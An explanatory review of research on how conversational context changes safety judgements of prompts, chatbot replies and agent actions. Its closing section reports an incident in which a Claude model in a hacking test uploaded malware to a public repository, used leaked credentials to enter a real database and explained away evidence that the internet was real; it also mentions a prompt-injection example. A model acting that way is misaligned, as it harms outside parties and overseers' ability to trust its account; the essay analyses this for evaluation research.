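Many safety tests label only the prompt. *CASE-Bench* examines how far such labels depend on who is asking and why. It pairs each of 450 harmful-looking requests from SORRY-Bench, a collection for testing whether models refuse unsafe instructions, with two settings, one meant to make it safe to answer and the other to make it unsafe. In an invented example, a question about opening a lock might come from a student on a locksmith's course or from someone standing outside a neighbour's house. The descriptions follow Contextual Integrity, a theory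 of privacy based on who is passing what information to whom and on what terms. About 21 people judged each of the 900 combinations safe or unsafe.

The setting had a statistically significant effect on these judgements (p < 0.0001 in a z-test). The effect could still be small, because 900 items with 21 ratings each make almost 19,000 ratings. If the test pooled them all, a difference of about three percentage points between the safe and unsafe settings would have been enough to produce that p-value. The researchers call the effect substantial, which is plausible because they wrote the settings to produce opposite verdicts. For the same reason, the result shows that a setting can change a verdict but not how often this happens in ordinary use. The researchers made one exception, labelling every request about child-related crimes unsafe whatever the setting.

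The large panels are a strength. With 21 raters, the standard error of the share who call an item safe is at most 11 percentage points. If the setting made no difference to a request, its two panels would differ by more than about 30 points at most 5% of the time. Most of the studies of online comments used three to five raters per condition, so their results for any single message are much less precise.

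Seven language models judged the same items, and their agreement with the human majority ranged from 78% of items (GPT-4o) to 89% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet). Mismatches were most noticeable for commercial models in safe settings, where people judged an answer acceptable and the models did not. All seven models date from 2024 or earlier, so these figures are a poor guide to current models.

Raters in *CASE-Bench* read a description of the user that they could take as fact. In a real conversation, a chatbot usually has only the user's word for a claim such as training to be a locksmith, and a rater who reads the conversation has to decide whether to believe it. The items also contain no reply, so raters judged only whether it would be safe to answer. A model can still respond safely to a dangerous request by refusing or giving harmless general advice.

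### Prompt labels and exchange labels

In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) measured how often a label on the prompt agrees with a label on the exchange. They put 6,000 prompts to seven models with 2 to 27 billion parameters and kept 41,944 exchanges after dropping 56 without a clear label. The prompt labels came from the public datasets that supplied the prompts. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite labeled the exchanges by judging whether each reply complied with a malicious intent. The two labels agreed on only 50.46% of exchanges, with a kappa of 0.06.

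The published totals are enough to work out roughly how many exchanges fell into each combination.

| | Harmful reply | Safe reply |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt labelled malicious | 1,490 | 20,730 |
| Prompt labelled benign | 50 | 19,680 |

Almost all the disagreement comes from safe replies to prompts labelled malicious. *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* (2026), a study of 1,250 replies, calls the opposite case, a harmful reply to a safe prompt, "drift". Drift was rare here, so the malicious label caught about 97% of the harmful exchanges, but 93% of the exchanges it flagged were safe.

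The 50% agreement mostly reflects the choice of prompts rather than chance. About 53% of the prompts were labelled malicious, but only 3.7% of the replies were harmful, so the prompt and reply labels could not have agreed on more than about 51% of exchanges. If only 5% of the prompts had been malicious and the models had behaved the same way, the labels would have agreed about 95% of the time.

The labels also measure different things. About 84% of the malicious prompts came from two datasets in which "malicious" means *prompt injection*, an attempt to override a system's instructions. A message that tells a chatbot to forget its instructions and talk like a pirate is a prompt injection, but the reply is unlikely to hurt anyone. Mishra and colleagues acknowledge this difference, which probably explains part of the disagreement, but they don't report how much.

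Even a carefully defined prompt label could not predict the exchange label, because models respond differently to the same prompt. In this experiment, 509 prompts drew a harmful reply from at least one model. Of these, 159 drew a harmful reply from only one model, and just 18 drew one from all seven.

Two people checked a sample of 1,050 exchanges, 150 from each model. Gemini agreed with the first person on 95.4% of them and with the second on 92.6%, the same rate at which the two people agreed with each other. Their standards still differed widely, because the first person called 161 exchanges harmful and the second only 103. The counts imply that, of the 163 exchanges Gemini labelled harmful, the first person also labelled about 138 harmful and the second about 94.

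Harmful exchanges were about four times as common in this sample as in the whole collection, so it cannot have been a simple random sample. If the sample was otherwise typical, the two people would have judged about 3% and 6% of the whole collection harmful. Either figure supports the main finding that most replies to prompts labelled malicious were safe. The prompt labels matched the two people's verdicts on 61% and 57% of the sample, so the gap between prompt labels and verdicts on exchanges is not only due to Gemini's judgments.

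Mishra and colleagues also trained five automatic classifiers to recognise harmful exchanges. The best of them, based on Meta's Llama Guard, scored 0.885 when it was given the prompt and the reply, on a scale where 1 is perfect and guessing would score about 0.04. Without the reply, it scored 0.052, though the comparison is a little unfair because the classifier was trained on examples that included replies. The five classifiers reached most of their full score with only the first third of the reply, probably because refusals are usually clear early on. The experiment did not test a classifier on the reply alone.

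### The same advice for different users

The same exchange can be safe for one user and dangerous for another. Advice on losing weight quickly may do little harm to a healthy 27-year-old runner but serious harm to a 17-year-old who has just finished treatment for anorexia. A judge who reads the full conversation still won't learn such facts if the user doesn't mention them.

Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025), in *Safe for Whom?*, tested how much this knowledge matters. They collected answers from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to questions anyone might ask about health and personal finance. People who had worked in those fields wrote profiles of imaginary clients with low, medium or high vulnerability. A highly vulnerable client might be in debt, ill and isolated. A judge then scored each answer from 1 (highly dangerous) to 7 (exceptionally safe), once for a generic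 user and once for a particular client.

OpenAI's model o3, not a person, judged the answers. Without a client profile, it scored them about 5, or "safe". For highly vulnerable clients, the same answers scored about 3, or "somewhat unsafe". For moderately vulnerable clients, the score fell to about 4 on health questions and hardly changed on financial ones. For clients with low vulnerability, it stayed the same or rose slightly.

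This is good evidence of how o3 scores advice but weaker evidence of how dangerous the advice is, because Kempermann and colleagues did not compare the scores with those of human experts. They suggest that the consistent pattern across three chatbots and two subjects is preliminary evidence that o3 is a reliable judge. But o3 scored everything, so any bias it had would have been just as consistent. The prompt also told o3 to consider the client, and o3 may mark down any advice to someone with many problems. Researchers could check this by giving o3 profiles of people whose problems are unrelated to the question. If the scores fell just as far, o3 would be reacting to vulnerability in general.

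Other work suggests that model judges don't always make good use of such information. Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, tested 13 models as judges of whether prompts were safe. On 194 English prompts, explaining unfamiliar slang and recent events raised the judges' average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, by 0.06. Irrelevant explanations did little harm. However, when the instructions redefined "unsafe", the models mostly kept to their own definitions. Alloula and colleagues also cite research in which commonly used safety judges missed many unsafe cases when they had to take a user's profile into account. That is the opposite of what o3 did, so researchers can't assume that all model judges treat personal information the same way.

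The chatbots in the experiment by Kempermann and colleagues had not seen the clients' profiles, so a score of 3 means that the advice could hurt that client, not that the chatbot ignored something the client had said. A developer should show the judge only what the model could see when testing whether the model behaved reasonably, but should add information about the user, such as a profile, when testing whether its advice hurts people.

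In a second experiment, the researchers added one, three or five facts about the client to the question so that the chatbots could adapt their advice. This raised the scores for highly vulnerable clients from about 3 to almost 4, still a point lower than the judge gave without a profile. The choice of facts made no significant difference. Ordinary users said they would mention nearly the same facts that professionals considered most relevant, although what people actually type may differ.

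### Instructions for judging replies

Researchers who collect labels for chatbot replies usually tell raters to take the user's message into account. The guidelines in *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (2024), for example, asked people to judge 2,000 responses "given the prompt". A response was unsafe if any part of it created a risk of harm or made an existing one worse.

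In *DICES Dataset* (2023), raters saw a conversation and assessed its last turn, which was highlighted. But the paper describes several of the questions as being about the conversation, including one on whether it contains unfair bias. If a user makes a racist remark and the chatbot objects, raters who judge the whole conversation could report bias while those who judge only the last turn report none.

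The distinction is especially important for companion chatbots, because users tell them about their problems and expect sympathy. Juneja and Lomidze judged each reply in light of the user's previous message, because reassurance can help in an ordinary conversation and do harm in a risky one. To check GPT-5's safety labels, they labelled 250 exchanges themselves and agreed with GPT-5 on 86.8% of them. Labelling every reply harmless would have matched the researchers' labels about 85% of the time, if they found harm about as often as GPT-5 did.

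Chu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When Chatbots Accommodate*, sorted replies into seven types instead of calling them safe or unsafe. The replies came from people's conversations with Replika, Character.AI and a chatbot based on GPT-4.1. One type was agreement with a belief the user had expressed, which nobody could recognise from the reply alone. Judges saw up to four earlier turns. Two of the researchers labelled 300 exchanges and agreed fairly well (kappa 0.66).

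The model Gemini 3 Flash then labelled all of the roughly 47,000 turns. It agreed with the two researchers about as well as they agreed with each other, but it identified only about a third of the replies they judged to push back, set a boundary or refer the user to other help. Its labels therefore understate how often companion chatbots respond in these ways, so Chu and colleagues treat their figures for such replies as minimums.

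*AICompanionBench* (2026) instructs judges to label a whole segment of conversation safe or unsafe and to choose the one category that best describes the chatbot's behaviour. Judging the whole segment suits harm that builds up gradually. But a developer who wants to correct the chatbot still has to find the reply at fault, and two judges could reasonably disagree about whether one bad reply makes a long segment unsafe.

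By contrast, *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (2025) gave its judge, GPT-5-mini, a description of the case but not the earlier conversation. The researchers feared that the chatbot's earlier replies would influence the verdict on the current one. This worry is reasonable, because a rater who has just read three terrible replies may judge the fourth too harshly.

Their solution also has problems. The description included the expected outcome of the case, which could be a suicide, and a judge who knows that a story ends badly may see warning signs that were not obvious at the time. Without the earlier replies, the judge also can't tell whether the chatbot has been encouraging the same idea for an hour. Showing the history but asking for a verdict only on the latest reply, as in *DICES Dataset*, avoids both problems, but the earlier replies may still influence the verdict.

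### Paired tests of chatbot replies

None of these studies shows how often people change their verdict on a chatbot's reply when they see the conversation. Nobody appears to have published a paired study of this, like those of online comments, using replies from real conversations between people and chatbots. This is the main gap in the evidence, because developers now rely on verdicts about chatbot replies at least as much as on those about comments.

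Sun and colleagues built DiaSafety, a collection of about 11,500 messages with replies. Crowd workers first judged each reply alone. If it seemed safe, workers judged it again alongside the message it answered. People did all the labelling for three kinds of harm: offending the user, ignoring a risk to the user and expressing bias. In these categories, the published data contain 5,671 replies that had seemed safe alone, and workers judged 2,799 of them (49%) unsafe in context.

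That percentage is not an estimate of how often context changes verdicts on chatbot replies:

- The researchers looked for messages likely to draw unsafe replies, and used a classifier to find promising cases.
- They discarded replies that looked unsafe alone, so they could not observe context making a reply look better.
- Most of the replies were written by people on Reddit. The rest came from early chatbots such as DialoGPT and Blenderbot.
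- Workers often disagreed with each other (kappa was between 0.24 and 0.50 for the three categories), so some verdicts would have changed without any context.

The automatic classifiers that Sun and colleagues trained give some idea of which harms depend most on the user's message. For replies that ignored a risk, the F1 score was 77% with the message and 59% without it. For unqualified medical advice, it was 95% with the message and 91% without it, because a classifier can recognise medical advice from the reply alone.

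The researchers also found that Detoxify, a widely used toxicity detector, caught only 5% of the unsafe replies when given them alone. The rate was low partly because they had already used it to remove replies that looked toxic. But Perspective, a detector they had not used as a filter, caught only 6%.

*Beyond the Final Prompt* (2026) compares the answers that models give with and without the earlier conversation. An estimated 45% of the answers differ materially (95% confidence interval 34% to 56%), so users' messages evidently often depend on what came before. But because the answers changed, the experiment does not show how raters would judge the same answer with and without the conversation.

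Researchers could adapt the method of *DailySafe* to fill the gap. They would keep the reply the same and edit one earlier message, so that the reply was safe in one version of the conversation and unsafe in the other. One panel would judge each version, and two isolated panels would supply the noise floor. This test would show how well raters use the conversation. To learn how often context matters in practice, researchers would also need a random sample of real conversations.

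The effect could be smaller for modern assistants than DiaSafety suggests, because they write longer replies, and long replies often repeat the question. The replies in DiaSafety average 15 words and Replika's average 38, while the answers in *Beyond the Final Prompt* average about 110 when the model has the whole conversation. In an example from Mishra and colleagues, a model writes that it will explain how to get into a neighbour's Wi-Fi, so a rater who read only that reply would know what the user had asked for.

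But a longer reply does not help the rater when the chatbot overlooked a crucial fact from earlier in the conversation. A hundred-word reply about the car park's prices and opening hours would look safe to a rater who did not know the van's height.

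## How much of the conversation a judge needs

Showing a judge more of the conversation does not always produce a better verdict, because people skim long threads. As a hypothetical example, suppose the message just before the target settles 70% of the cases that depend on context, and the whole thread settles all of them. If 90% of raters read a single earlier message but only half read a long thread, a rater shown one message learns the deciding fact 63% of the time (0.7 × 0.9), and a rater shown the thread learns it 50% of the time. Pavlopoulos and colleagues observed raters ignoring long threads altogether.

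### Zero, three or seven earlier messages

Siro, Aliannejadi and de Rijke (2024), in *Context Does Matter*, varied how much of a conversation raters saw. They took replies from 40 conversations in which one person wanted a film to watch and another, playing the system, recommended one. The conversations were usually 10 or 11 messages long, with about 14 words per message. Raters saw the user's latest message and the reply to it, plus zero, three or seven earlier messages. Three people judged each reply in each condition.

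In one task, raters decided whether the recommended film was relevant to the user's request. In another, they rated how useful the reply was on a three-point scale. For the usefulness rating they also saw the user's next message, because a film can fit the request and still not appeal to the user. These are ratings of quality, not harm, so the results may not carry over to safety labels. But the relevance task resembles a safety judgement in that the rater has to compare a reply with something the user said earlier.

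Raters who saw no earlier messages rated more replies as relevant and more as useful. Siro and colleagues suggest that these raters gave the system the benefit of the doubt because they had no evidence against it. Safety raters could make the same mistake with a reply like "Yes, that should work", which looks fine if they haven't seen the messages that show what the user is planning.

The amount of context that produced the most agreement (kappa) differed between the two tasks.

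| Earlier messages shown | Relevance | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| 3 | 0.61 | 0.68 |
| 7 | 0.70 | 0.56 |

People in these conversations tended to say what they wanted near the start, so relevance raters needed the early messages. Usefulness raters could rely on the user's reaction, but the full history sometimes contradicted it. For example, a user might agree to watch a recommended film after mentioning earlier that they had already seen it. One rater could call the recommendation useless, while another could call it useful because the user accepted it.

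With only about 40 replies, each kappa has a standard error of roughly 0.1, so the rise for relevance and the fall for usefulness could both be chance. There is better evidence that context changed the labels themselves. Relevance labels made with zero and seven earlier messages matched on 61% of replies. If the two labels were about equally common, the kappas imply that even two individual raters in the same condition would match on at least 76%. Usefulness labels matched on only 15%, while random answers spread evenly over the scale would match on one in three, so the raters in the two conditions must have used the scale very differently.

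### Summaries in place of the conversation

Siro and colleagues also tested whether something shorter could replace the conversation. Instead of all the earlier messages, raters saw either the first message in which the user asked for a film or stated a preference, a short statement of what the user wanted, or a summary less than half as long as the conversation. The researchers found the first message by searching for phrases such as "looking for". GPT-4 wrote the statements and summaries.

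| Shown besides the latest exchange | Kappa, relevance | Kappa, usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| Seven earlier messages | 0.70 | 0.56 |
| The user's first request, copied | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| GPT-4's statement of what the user wanted | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| GPT-4's summary | 0.60 | 0.63 |

The copied request produced the highest agreement and took very little reading. But raters who all see the same line have less to disagree about, and the researchers acknowledge that the agreed label may not have been the most accurate. Raters also called 60% of replies not useful when they saw the request, but 45% when they saw the summary. Without ratings from the original users, we can't tell which figure is more accurate.

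GPT-4's summaries had more obvious faults. They sometimes got the order of events wrong, and raters complained that the summaries did not convey the user's emotions. The researchers regenerated 15 summaries because they mentioned fewer than two-thirds of the films in the conversation. Newer models would probably make fewer of these errors.

Even a well-written summary can also omit a dangerous detail, because the detail may look trivial when the summariser decides what to include. Few people summarising a chat about a road trip would include the height of the van. A developer could instead show the model the final reply and ask it to pick out everything relevant from the conversation. But the model would then do much of the judging, and the human rater would miss whatever it missed. Copying the user's first request can leave out the van's height too, because the driver may have started by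 asking about something else.

### Four turns or sixteen

Chu and colleagues had a model sort companion chatbots' replies into types, and tested whether four earlier turns (messages from either side) were enough context for this. Claude Opus 4.8 relabelled a fifth of the conversations using 4, 8, 12 and 16 earlier turns as context. The table shows how often the labels made with 8, 12 and 16 turns matched those made with four.

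| Earlier turns | Matching labels, user turns | Matching labels, chatbot replies |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 95.8% | 90.0% |
| 12 | 95.6% | 89.3% |
| 16 | 95.4% | 89.6% |

Going from 8 turns to 16 made almost no further difference. Either the fifth to eighth turns contain nearly all the additional information that matters, or many of the label changes come from the model's inconsistency. Labelling twice with the same four turns would show which explanation is right.

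The choice of model affected the labels more than the length of the window did. Claude and Gemini 3 Flash, which had labelled the whole collection, disagreed on 13.5% of user turns and 24.4% of replies. Chu and colleagues write that switching models changed labels 3 to 5 times as often as quadrupling the window, but their published agreement rates imply about 3 times as often for user turns and a little over twice as often for replies. A developer with a limited budget would still do better to compare models than to lengthen the window from 4 turns to 16.

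Every condition in this test included at least four earlier turns, so it doesn't show that judges can ignore the conversation. The overall agreement figure could also hide changes in the rare labels that matter most for safety. Replies that push back, set a boundary, refer the user elsewhere or agree with a user's belief make up only 4% of the total, so all of those labels could change while overall agreement stayed at 96%.

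A four-turn window can also cut off the one message that matters. In *TAF-MED*, Jamil and Schmitt (2026) built 500 medical conversations with three user messages each. In the first message, the user describes a serious illness, says they intend to treat it themselves and asks about medication. The next two pursue the same plan with questions that could look purely informational, such as what doctors usually prescribe. A judge who labels the chatbot's third reply with four earlier turns sees the user's second and third messages and the chatbot's first two replies, but not the user's first message, which states the plan. The chatbot's first reply might mention the plan, but the judge can't count on that. Adding the opening message to the window would solve the problem here, but not in the van conversation if the height came up in the middle.

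### Reading the whole thread

In *Introducing CAD*, Vidgen, Nguyen and colleagues (2021) had annotators work through entire Reddit discussions in order, so they knew all the previous messages when they labelled each one. The resulting Contextual Abuse Dataset contains about 25,000 posts and comments from 16 communities. After four weeks of training, two annotators labelled every entry and discussed each disagreement with an expert until they reached a consensus. The expert then reviewed all the labels for consistency.

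The annotators also recorded whether they had needed context to choose each label. Collecting these self-reports is much cheaper than paying a second panel to judge the messages in isolation, but someone who has read a thread can't easily tell how its last message would have looked without it. They may think an insult was obvious when a newcomer would have missed it, or think they needed the thread to understand a message that was clear on its own. The share of entries marked as needing context therefore can't be compared with the rates of changed verdicts in paired studies.

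Annotators could not always tell what a message meant, even by reading the thread carefully. Vidgen and colleagues explain that people use the phrase "orange man bad" to mock Donald Trump's critics, although it looks like an attack on Trump himself. Annotators need to know this convention, which the earlier messages may not explain. Seeing the full thread did not guarantee that annotators would agree, either. Yu and colleagues report a kappa of only 0.267 for this dataset, although its annotators had to choose among six main categories and many subcategories, which makes agreement harder than with a simple yes or no.

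### Messages that came later

Later messages can also change a verdict, sometimes by revealing what was already true. If someone answers an apparent insult with a joke about seeing its author at dinner, the two were probably already friends when the first message was sent. A moderator has good reason to take that into account.

In other cases, later messages reveal something the author could not have known. Suppose a user asks a chatbot for the maximum daily dose of a painkiller, the chatbot gives the correct figure, and the user then writes that they have already taken three times as much. A judge who has read the last message may think the chatbot should have asked more questions first. That could be useful advice for designing chatbots, but it is a harsh verdict on a reply that was reasonable at the time.

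Jamil and Schmitt guard against hindsight. Their instructions call for labelling each reply from the dialogue up to that point, and they gave only that dialogue to GPT-4o, which labelled the 12,000 replies from eight chatbots. Hindsight could have made a large difference. Of the 2,915 conversations that began with a safe reply, 61% later included unsafe guidance, such as a recommended drug or dose. A judge who knew that the chatbot would soon give unsafe guidance might mark down its first refusal as too weak. A judge might also excuse an unsafe second reply as a one-off mistake after seeing a safe third one, which followed in 495 of the 2,521 conversations with an unsafe second reply.

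The usefulness ratings by Siro and colleagues offer some evidence about how seeing a later message affects raters. Among raters without any history, those who judged usefulness after seeing the user's next message agreed more with each other than those who judged relevance without it (0.64 against 0.53). The researchers attribute the higher agreement to the user's feedback, but the two groups answered different questions on different scales, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the next message. A direct test would have raters label a reply, then label it again after seeing the next message.

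A user's reaction is also a poor guide to safety. People can be grateful for reassurance that harms them, and the Replika user who hears that the app will help them keep drinking may well thank it. If a rater treats thanks as evidence that the reply was good, seeing the later message makes the safety label less accurate.

### Showing context only where it matters

Most comments get the same label with or without their parent, so a moderator could save time by reading the parent only when it is likely to change the label. Xenos and colleagues trained a model to predict a comment's context sensitivity from its text alone. Their best version, based on the language model BERT, had an area under the ROC curve of about 80%, which means that it scores a randomly chosen context-sensitive comment higher than a randomly chosen other comment about 80% of the time. In early trials, adding the parent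 did not improve the predictions, so the system can decide whether a moderator needs the parent without processing it first.

Of the 250 comments that the model ranked highest among about two million, 39.6% passed the threshold for context sensitivity, compared with 17.2% of random comments. Raters also found the parent comment helpful more often for the top-ranked comments.

Some comments pass this threshold by chance, especially those that divide raters, so a model could score well just by finding divisive comments. But if each comment had ten isolated ratings and five in context, at most about 21% would pass by chance, even if the model had picked only the kind of comment most likely to do so. The 39.6% is well above that, so the model probably did find comments whose parents matter. However, these were the top 250 of two million comments, and a moderator who needed to flag a few thousand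 out of every ten thousand would get a much smaller share of comments whose parents matter.

The accuracy test counted a comment as context-sensitive only if it looked less toxic in context, which requires that some raters objected to it in isolation. The test therefore measures how well the model finds harmless comments that look toxic, but not whether it can find replies like "A brick is more effective", which look harmless until raters see the parent comment.

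To estimate how much reading selective context could save, suppose that five raters label each of 10,000 comments, reading 250 words a minute. Suppose also that the isolated label is wrong for 500 of the comments and that seeing the parent always corrects the error. In the news data, the average comment had 56.5 words and the average parent 68.8, so adding the parent more than doubles the reading. If the predictor's scores follow two normal curves with equal spread and the area under its ROC curve is 80%, it can flag 75% of the 500 comments that need context along with 30% of the 9,500 that don't, or 3,225 in total.

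| Policy | Comments shown with parent | Total reading time | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never show the parent | 0 | 188 hours | 500 |
| Show it where predicted | 3,225 | 262 hours | 125 |
| Always show it | 10,000 | 418 hours | 0 |

Selective context takes 74 extra hours and corrects 375 labels, or about 12 minutes per correction. Showing the parent for the remaining comments takes another 155 hours and corrects 125 labels, or about 75 minutes per correction. Selective context is therefore the best policy for a platform that would spend between 12 and 75 minutes of rater time to avoid a wrong label. A platform that would spend less should never show the parent, and one that would spend more should always show it.

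The blind spot makes selective context less attractive. Suppose that half of the 500 errors are comments that look harmless in isolation, and that the predictor flags these no more often than comments that don't need context. Selective context then corrects about 262 labels instead of 375. Each correction takes about 16 minutes, and each of the rest would take about 40, so the range in which selective context is best narrows to 16 to 40 minutes per correction. The remaining errors are also mostly hidden abuse, which a platform may consider worse than wrongly flagged jokes.

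### Whether early classifiers used the conversation

Showing an automatic judge the parent comment costs very little, but the judge may not use it well. Early experiments with classifiers gave conflicting results. In the table below, the scores from Pavlopoulos and colleagues are areas under the ROC curve, and the others are F1 scores.

| Study and classifier | Target only | Target with context |
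|---|---|---|
| Pavlopoulos and colleagues, Perspective | 79.3% | 81.9% |
| Pavlopoulos and colleagues, BERT trained on 100,000 news comments | 78.1% | 81.7% |
| Menini and colleagues, BERT | 0.893 (tested on isolated labels) | 0.766 (tested on in-context labels) |
| Yu and colleagues, RoBERTa | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| Yu and colleagues, RoBERTa with extra training | 0.61 | 0.64 |

Pavlopoulos and colleagues concluded that they had no evidence of a benefit from context. Their two best systems improved when the researchers added the parent comment to the text, but not by a statistically significant amount, and the classifiers they trained on their own Wikipedia labels showed no consistent gain. The experiment had little chance of detecting a benefit, because only 151 of the 10,000 comments with in-context labels were toxic. That left about 90 toxic comments for training and 30 for each test. Few of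 those would have depended on the parent, so a classifier had very few examples from which to learn to use context, and using it could have improved few of the test results.

The lower scores in the study by Menini and colleagues do not show that context confuses classifiers, because the researchers changed the input and the labels together. They did not report how a classifier that saw only the tweet performed on in-context labels, so it is unclear whether the earlier tweets helped or hurt. The in-context labels were probably harder to predict because they were less closely tied to profanity. A shortage of abusive examples does not explain the gap, which remained when the researchers gave both datasets the same number of abusive tweets (0.903 against 0.772).

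The classifiers also received different numbers of earlier tweets. BERT scored 0.766 with one earlier tweet and 0.756 with all of them, and no classifier's score differed significantly with the number of earlier tweets. Nearly half of the tweets had only one earlier tweet, so allowing more often added nothing. Deleted tweets had left gaps in some of the other threads.

Yu and colleagues had the best conditions for finding a benefit, because 38% of their labels changed with context. Adding the parent raised the F1 score by 0.02 or 0.03 under all four training methods they tried. They call the improvement significant, but they compared every model with the simplest one, which saw only the target and had no extra training. The model that added only the parent was not significantly better. The significant results come from models that had both the parent and extra training, so they don't isolate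 the effect of context. The gain is still credible because it appeared under every training method. Counter-speech gained most under two of the methods and hate under the other two.

Much of the disagreement between these studies comes from how often the parent comment mattered in their data. Xenos and colleagues found the same pattern within a single dataset. Adding the parent made no visible difference to Perspective's average error across all their news comments, but it reduced the error on comments whose human toxicity ratings had changed by at least 20 percentage points with context. This is weak evidence that Perspective's scores reflected the meaning of the conversation. People rated most of those comments less toxic in context, so anything that lowered Perspective's scores would have reduced the error, and surrounding a swear word with more text may have been enough to lower them.

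### Whether language models use context now

Modern language models can follow a conversation far better than those classifiers, but even when a model interprets the context correctly, its verdict may not change. Experiments by Alloula and colleagues suggest when this happens, though the evidence is only indirect for conversations because the context they supplied was short explanations of slang, local references and recent events, not earlier messages.

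Explanations helped on English prompts about things that had appeared after July 2024, close to the end of the models' training data. They did not consistently help on 779 prompts in French, Arabic, Korean and Japanese, probably because the models already knew most of the terms. The judges kept the same verdict on more than 70% of those 779 prompts whatever context they received, and changed their verdicts more often when a prompt contained rare words. This suggests that context has the most effect when it tells the model something it doesn't already know.

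Judges were much worse at setting aside their prior notions of safety. When the researchers redefined "unsafe" so that more than 15% of verdicts on the multilingual prompts should have changed, only about 5% did. More than twice as many changed when the researchers asked the models to sort the same prompts into categories called "1" and "2", without mentioning safety, which shows that the models could follow the new rules. Most judges also correctly applied an absurd rule under which only ball sports were unsafe, but on prompts that really were harmful, some judges, including the Claude models, misapplied it 15% to 45% of the time.

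If judges treat conversations the same way, they should do well when an earlier message explains what "it" or "that" refers to, and worse when the conversation makes a word they strongly associate with abuse acceptable. A tweet full of friendly swearing would then be harder to judge than the brick comment. This prediction is untested. Newer models may also be more flexible, since the judges in the experiment included GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which are no longer the strongest.

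Alloula and colleagues also cite ContextualJudgeBench, a 2025 test by Xu and colleagues in which the best judge, OpenAI's o1, barely reached 55% accuracy. The context in that test is mostly reference documents that an answer is supposed to draw on, so the result is weak evidence of whether a model can tell a joke from a threat by reading the previous message.

The model judge in the medical conversations did much better. GPT-4o's labels matched those two physicians had agreed on after discussion 94.3% of the time (kappa 0.895). But GPT-4o may not have used the conversation, because the user announced a plan to self-treat in all 500 scenarios. A judge could have read only the reply and flagged any specific advice about medication. To test whether a judge uses the conversation, Jamil and Schmitt could add users who ask the same questions for a harmless reason, such as a nursing student revising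 for an exam. The correct label for the same reply would then depend on the first message.

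## Judging what an agent did

An *agent* is a language model that uses tools to carry out a task, for example by sending emails, editing files or filling in web forms. A *run* is the full record of one task: the instructions, the agent's actions and everything the tools returned. A person judging a chatbot's reply mostly needs the conversation, but an agent may take hundreds of actions after a single instruction from the user.

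Suppose an office manager asks an agent to free up disk space, and the agent deletes a folder of old invoices. The command looks the same whatever the circumstances, but a judge who knows more could reach three separate verdicts:

1. The action was harmful, if the company needed the invoices and had no other copy.
2. The agent broke its instructions, if the manager had told it to leave the accounts alone.
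3. The agent acted badly given what it knew, if it had just read an email from the auditors asking for that folder.

Any of these can be true without the others. If the company had a second copy, an agent that ignored the auditors' email acted badly but did no harm. If there was no email, no rule and no second copy, the deletion was harmful, but the agent may have done nothing wrong.

Each verdict depends on different parts of the context.

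| Context | What it can reveal | Verdict it mainly affects |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions and permissions | Whether anyone had allowed or forbidden the action | Broke its instructions |
| Tool results before the action | What the agent had seen when it acted | Acted badly |
| The setting | Whether the systems and people were real | Harmful |
| What followed | Who lost what | Harmful |
| The agent's written reasoning | How it interpreted the evidence | Acted badly |

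Later events should not affect the third verdict unless the agent could have foreseen them. For the same reason, a chatbot's correct answer about a dose does not become careless when the user later mentions an overdose.

### The malicious upload

In September 2026, Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which covers four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real computer systems during tests of their hacking skills. In each test, the model had to find a piece of secret information on a fictional company's computers. The instructions said it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

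In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a package containing malware to PyPI, a public repository that Python programmers use to share and install code. The verdict on the upload changes as the judge learns more.

| What the judge learns | Harmful? | Broke its instructions? | Acted badly given what it knew? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model uploaded malicious software to a public repository | Probably | Unknown | Probably |
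| It was doing a hacking exercise, and its instructions said it had no internet access | Probably not | Probably not | Probably not |
| The internet was real, and 15 outside systems installed the software | Yes | Unclear | Apparently not, because the instructions had misinformed it |
| The model had seen strong evidence that the internet was real and had explained it away | Yes | Unclear | Yes |

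The harm was limited. PyPI removed the package within an hour, and Anthropic believes all 15 systems belonged to security companies that install new packages in isolation to check them. But one of those systems leaked its access credentials, and the model used them to enter that company's live database.

The second verdict stays unclear because the instructions did not say which systems were off limits and contained a false statement about the internet. Most people would still assume that permission to attack a fictional company does not extend to real ones.

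Anthropic moved from the third row of the table to the fourth. In July, it reported three of the incidents after reviewing 141,006 test runs, and described them as closer to operational failures than to bad behaviour by the models. In September, it wrote that it should not have relied on Claude's stated beliefs to make such strong claims about what Claude believed. It now judged that the models had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly. The actions and their consequences were the same both times, but by September Anthropic had examined the evidence available to the models more closely. Anthropic is judging its own products, but it has also given METR, an independent evaluator, access to investigate.

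### Evidence the model discounted

To find out whether Mythos 5 could have recognised the real internet, Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each tool result from the run on its own. They judged 79% of the results to be likely products of real systems. During the run, the model had clearly labelled the evidence as real in only three cases, about 1%. It had described 72% of the results as part of the simulation and ignored the question for the other 27%. (The percentages must cover only part of the run, since it contained over 1,800 actions.)

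Here the isolated verdicts were more accurate than the ones made in context, the reverse of what usually happens with online comments. The context contained a false instruction and a plan that the model had already started to carry out. But the gap between 79% and 1% overstates the bias, because the separate copies had to answer a direct question, while the figure for the run counts only what the model happened to write. The copies also had not read that there was no internet access. A model that trusts its instructions has some reason to treat realistic surroundings as simulated.

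A second experiment gives better evidence of recklessness. Anthropic went back to just before the model committed to the upload, edited the record to make the internet look more real, and let the model continue from there many times. The share of replays in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside the exercise stayed at about 45%. If the model had acted because it sincerely believed it was in a simulation, weakening that belief should have made it act this way less often.

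When one added line stated that the system was on the public internet, the model never uploaded the package by the original route, but in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to do so. This fits a verdict of recklessness better than one of malice, because the model avoided a known harm but accepted a serious risk of one.

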